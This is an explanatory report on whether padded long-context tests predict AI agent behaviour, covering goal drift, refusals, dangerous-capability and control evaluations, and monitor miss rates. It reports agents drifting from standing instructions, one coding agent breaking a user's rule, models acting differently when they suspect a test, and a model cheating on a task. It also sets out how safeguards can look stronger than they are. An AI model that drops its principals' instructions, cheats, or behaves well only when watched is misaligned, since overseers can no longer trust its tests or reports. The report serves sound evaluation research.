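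The researchers then replaced the whole profit phase with one token repeated to fill the same length. Drift was much lower for every model, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for failing to sell, and it barely grew with length. The original goal was as far back in the context as before, so distance alone can't explain most of the drift. A developer who tested these agents only with padding would have greatly underestimated the drift.

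After many rounds of buying high-emission stocks, the agents kept buying them when they should have stopped. Arike and colleagues suggest that the agents were repeating a pattern. To test this, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with nonsense but kept the user's messages. Drift scores rose as the amount of nonsense grew. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies the nonsense also can't trade, so its drift score rises even if its goal hasn't changed. Confusion can likewise change an agent's refusal rate without any change in its priorities.

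Newer models drift less, but some drift after taking over a transcript in which another model has already drifted. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar simulation in which the goal was profit and the messages pushed toward lower emissions. Over 30 rounds, every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. The researchers then had the newer models take over a 30-round transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. The takeover test used only one transcript, so a different one might have affected other models.

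Drift also varied with the setting. When the agents instead had to prioritize patients in an emergency room queue, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than trading, but the runs also differed in length and in the values involved.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents in small but realistic codebases. An agent carried out 12 requests in random order under a standing instruction, such as one to favor speed over repeated security checks. The code contained comments arguing against the instruction. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it broke the instruction in all ten runs. It showed little drift when the instruction favored security and the comments favored speed.

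GPT-5 mini kept its goal in the trading simulation but abandoned it in the codebase. It drifted toward better security, so its disobedience wasn't necessarily unsafe, although someone who can edit the code could exploit this tendency. Saebo and colleagues left refusals out of the score because a refusal doesn't show which option the agent would have chosen. The drift would not have appeared in a refusal rate, since an agent can fulfill every request and still break the rule about how to do so.

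### Do padded and natural results agree?

No published experiment appears to test the same model version's refusals both with padding and in a long natural transcript. The closest evidence is for GPT-5, which kept refusing AgentHarm tasks as the padding grew. OpenAI also reported that an updated version of GPT-5 remained reliable in long conversations. Both results suggest stability, but they come from different versions and very different tasks, and OpenAI had worked on the updated version's reliability in such conversations. For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, whose refusals changed most with padding, there are no results from natural transcripts to compare.

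Arike and colleagues tested the same models for goal drift with padding and with the agents' own history. Drift grew with length in both conditions, but only slightly with padding and much more with the agents' own history, so the padded test got the direction roughly right but greatly underestimated the size. All four models date from 2024, and none was in the padded refusal study.

A tester could make the same comparison for refusals by placing a harmful request at the end of a real agent transcript, then replacing the agent's earlier work with filler of the same length. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses this kind of control in ordinary conversations, swapping a model's earlier replies for neutral text of matching length. If the refusal rate stayed the same after the swap, padding would be an adequate substitute for that model and request. The tester would also need to include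 harmless requests in both versions to check whether the model could still do the work.

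## What can padded tests support in dangerous-capability and control evaluations?

Safety evaluators use long-context results in two kinds of evaluation. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm if it, or someone using it, tried to. In a typical task, an agent attacks a simulated computer network. In a control evaluation, evaluators assume that the model may be trying to cause harm and test whether safeguards, such as limited permissions or a second model that reads the transcript, would prevent it.

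In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the more serious error is underestimating the model's abilities, because the developer may then release it without the protections it needs. Overestimating them only leads the developer to spend too much on protection. In a control evaluation, the more serious error is overestimating the safeguards, because the developer may then let an agent work where nothing would stop it from causing harm.

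An agent that completes a dangerous task with 200,000 tokens of padding in its context can do the task, but one that fails might succeed in a different set-up. For a safeguard, a failure under padding is more informative than a pass. The failure may be a false alarm, but checking takes little work. A safeguard that passes has only been shown to work in padded contexts, and real ones may be harder.

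Padding can also make safeguards look better by weakening the agent they are supposed to stop. An agent as impaired as Grok 4 Fast was in the padded AgentHarm study would do little harm even with poor safeguards. A tester can check for this by running the same agent in the same padded context without safeguards. If the agent still rarely succeeds, the test shows very little about the safeguards.

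### Why failing under padding doesn't show inability

An evaluator can't rule out a long attack just because a model's performance collapses at 200,000 tokens. Anyone who wants the model to succeed can choose a scaffold that avoids the problem. On LOCA-bench, a different scaffold removed most of Qwen3.8-Max's decline.

An agent can also try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

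Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model fails some tasks however often it tries. The table shows three ways for a model to average a 10% success rate per attempt.

| Chance of success on each task | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 65% |
| 20% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 45% |
| 100% on a tenth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% |

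Measured results fall between these extremes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each of its software tasks six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, ten attempts at each would solve 99.9% of them. With the pattern METR found, ten attempts at each would solve about two-thirds.

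Repetition also helps most when the agent can tell which attempt worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Further submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. In many cyber tasks, the agent can easily tell whether it got into the system. Attempts at other kinds of harm may give less feedback. A failed attempt in the real world may also alert the target.

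Unless evaluators know how failures are spread across tasks, they can't use a padded score to estimate what persistent users could achieve. A single padded average doesn't show that spread, so they need to run each task several times.

### Larger token budgets

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task, partly to limit costs. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined what capabilities evaluations miss because of such caps. Agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction to keep their contexts within the window. They solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

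A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, although the total grows quickly with many tasks and repeated runs. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to give precise success rates. It also couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

A token cap affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. One test, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take a human about 2 hours. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased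 that task length to about 14 hours.

One reason more tokens help while padding hurts is that the agent uses its budget for work, such as trying a different approach or checking a result, whereas padding contributes nothing. Another is that an agent can use a budget of 50 million tokens while its context stays much shorter. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, used a scaffold that compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. Their budgets included input, and an agent reads its context again at every step, so 300 steps with a 100,000-token context use 30 million tokens. Such an agent could use its whole budget without ever reading a 200,000-token context, so a drop in performance on padded tests of that length might not affect it.

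The benefit of a larger budget depends heavily on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budgets for five benchmarks with much larger ones and averaged the results over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks in a terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
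| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, so there was less left to gain. FrontierMath's figure comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models. HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens didn't help, since its budget grew more than 600-fold.

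Each run got credit for its best submission, so none of these gains could have been negative. This scoring suits a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a single success may be enough to cause harm, but it hides cases in which an agent finds the right answer and later abandons it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. A company that wants to measure an agent's reliability should use that stricter count.

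AISI lists predicting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question. A padded test uses even less compute and resembles the long run less closely, so an evaluator who uses one to predict high-budget performance needs separate evidence that the prediction is reliable.

### Tasks that take a human more than a day

Direct tests of long tasks give better evidence about ability. METR summarizes its results as time horizons. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

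A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and the horizon doesn't correspond to a particular number of tokens.

METR also distinguishes long tasks from large ones. It doesn't count finding needles in a 10-million-word haystack as a long task, because many people could each search a part of it. Its typical long task is fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem, so the next step depends on what the agent has already tried. By this definition, a padded test can be a very short task even when its context is very long. If a model does well on METR's long tasks, a poor score on a padded test is no reason to doubt that it can do them.

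The 27-hour time horizon comes from tasks with answers that a program can check, and models do worse where success requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Real work may be harder than benchmarks in other ways. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work. This is one commentator's comparison of very different kinds of data, but it is a reason not to treat 27 hours as a measure of all work.

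The estimates are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses an earlier estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR then had few very long tasks; it has since added longer ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%.

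For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the upper end of such an interval matters more than the middle. If an evaluator assumes that Opus 4.6 can't do a 40-hour task because its estimated horizon is 12 hours, they are relying on a number that the data don't support.

Tenfold increases in time horizon aren't all equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Evaluators who extrapolate from short tasks to long ones therefore need some long tasks to check the result, just as those who extrapolate from padded tests need some natural transcripts.

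### What can a test with no misses prove?

In a control evaluation, the evaluator wants to show that the safeguards rarely miss harmful behavior. Suppose they miss nothing in 60 trials. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because a safeguard that misses 5% of cases has a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 trials without a miss. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials to 5% and solve for the miss rate *m*:

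(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 60 trials, *m* is 4.9%. A good approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 5% is low enough depends on the damage one miss could do. A company might accept it for mistakes that are easy to reverse, but not for the theft of its customers' data. One miss in the 60 trials would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

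The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and padding makes it easy to violate this assumption. A tester can turn ten transcripts into 60 by surrounding each with six different sets of essays in turn. If the essays never change the safeguard's result for a transcript, the tester still has only ten independent trials, and the highest plausible miss rate is 26%, however many sets of essays the tester adds.

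The limit also applies only to transcripts of the length and kind tested. A limit from 60 trials at 20,000 tokens doesn't apply at 500,000. Dividing the 60 trials equally among three lengths would leave only 20 trials per length and raise each limit to 13.9%. The lengths can't safely share one limit, because researchers have found that models miss more in longer transcripts. For this reason, a padded test that includes long contexts is better than a short test, but its limit still covers only padded transcripts.

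A test also needs harmless transcripts of the same length and kind, because a safeguard that flags everything would catch every harmful one. These are especially important in padded tests. If strange filler alone triggers a safeguard, it will seem to catch harmful behavior that it hasn't recognized, and it may miss the same behavior in an ordinary transcript.

### When the model suspects a test

Padding often looks artificial. An agent that finds 100,000 random tokens between its instructions and its first action has good reason to suspect a test. That matters little in a needle test, where the model can find the sentence either way, but it matters more when the test is supposed to show how the model would choose to behave. A model that suspects a test might hide an ability or avoid harm that it would cause in real use, and either would push the evaluator toward wrongly concluding that the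 model is safe.

Suspicion of being tested is common in at least some tests of current models. In November 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company searched transcripts from its automated behavior tests for signs of this suspicion, using tools that read a model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a specific choice it made.

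| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures don't show whether suspicion made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema criticizes the system card for offering almost no estimate of this effect. The percentages come from scenarios designed to test behavior, so the rates in padded tests and in ordinary work may be higher or lower.

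A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that a model can behave very differently when told that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave the model a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs normally, but in 7% when told in the prompt's first sentence that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

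The experiment took a few days and tested a single task, chosen because the sentence seemed likely to have an effect there, and peralice calls the results tentative. It also used an explicit statement, which is a much clearer sign of a test than padding. Still, if padding has even part of this effect on a model, a padded test will make the model's behavior look better than it is. An older model's results wouldn't reveal the problem, as the comparison with Fable 5.1 shows.

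More natural padding should reduce the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and text from real agent sessions is an obvious choice. But two unrelated sessions joined together can still look odd if the user's name, the files and the project suddenly change. Testers could measure suspicion in padded and natural contexts with the same method and report the difference along with the main result.

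### How to test the prediction

A validation study could test whether padded tests predict how often agents break a user's standing rule after 200,000 tokens, such as the rule that the sales tax agent must leave the invoice format unchanged. The study would compare natural, shuffled and padded contexts of equal length, using the same model and scaffold.

The tester would first collect transcripts of ordinary work by the model being tested. Another model's transcripts could contain different mistakes. The tester should also fix the rule for choosing transcripts in advance, because the runs that reach 200,000 tokens may be the ones that went badly. Each transcript would stop just before a step where the standing rule matters, and the agent would continue from there in one of four contexts:

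- natural, with the transcript as it happened
- shuffled, with the same steps in random order
- padded, with unrelated text of the same length in place of the steps
- short, with only the instructions and the next request

The user's instructions and the latest request would be in the same places in the three long versions, and the files on the computer would be identical in all four. If the files differed, the agent might do worse in the natural version only because it had already damaged them. Compaction would have to be off in every version or produce summaries that all kept the rule. A separate experiment could then test the effect of compaction.

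Each comparison between two contexts would isolate a different cause.

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Short and padded | Length alone has an effect |
| Padded and shuffled | The content of agent work has an effect |
| Shuffled and natural | The order of events has an effect |

The comparison between shuffled and natural contexts is the hardest to interpret. Shuffling can put an old copy of a file after the current one, which makes the context misleading as well as incoherent. It may also make the model suspect that it is being tested. Letting the agent reopen files would reduce the risk of it being misled by an old copy, and measuring suspicion in every version would show whether shuffling increases it.

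Before running the natural version, the tester would record a prediction based on the padded one, for example that the agent will break the rule in 10% of natural runs, give or take 5 points. If there are several models or kinds of failure, the tester could also predict how the models will rank and which failure will be most common. Without a recorded prediction, the tester could easily find some measure on which the two tests agree and report that one.

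The study needs enough transcripts to detect a difference that matters. If the agent breaks the rule in 10% of padded runs and 30% of natural ones, about 60 runs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 10% and 15%, it takes about 680 of each. Using the same transcripts in every version should reduce these numbers, because some transcripts will be difficult in any form. At AISI's average of $10 per run, 680 runs in each of the three long contexts would cost about $20,000. A smaller sample could miss a real difference, so a tester who finds none can't rule one out.

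A successful prediction would justify using padding for that model, scaffold and kind of task. A new version of the model would need at least a smaller check, since Fable 5.2 reacted to signs of a test in a way that Fable 5.1 did not. The study would also show more about the agent's next few steps than about its next few hours, because each run starts from a prepared context but the agent's own actions then determine what it reads.

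### Padded tests as a first screen

Even without such a study, padded tests are useful because they are cheap and quick to repeat. At Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens, reading a 200,000-token context costs $1.60. Sixty padded trials in which the model gives one short answer would cost about $100, while 60 agent runs at AISI's average would cost $600. The comparison is rough because the prices come from different models, and it leaves out the cost of collecting natural transcripts. A tester can also generate padded contexts at ten different lengths in an afternoon and rerun them after every change to the model or scaffold.

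Developers can use padded tests to find weak safeguards early. If a model that monitors transcripts misses an obvious problem surrounded by harmless text, its developer can improve the model before paying for more realistic trials.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a padded test can help the evaluator build a better scaffold. If a model's performance drops sharply between 150,000 and 200,000 tokens, compacting the context before it reaches 150,000 tokens may allow a more accurate measurement of what the model can do. The evaluator still has to run the long tasks, with a large token budget and several attempts at each, because a model that fails the padded test may succeed at them. In a control evaluation, a safeguard that passes the padded test still needs trials on natural transcripts, because it may fail on those.
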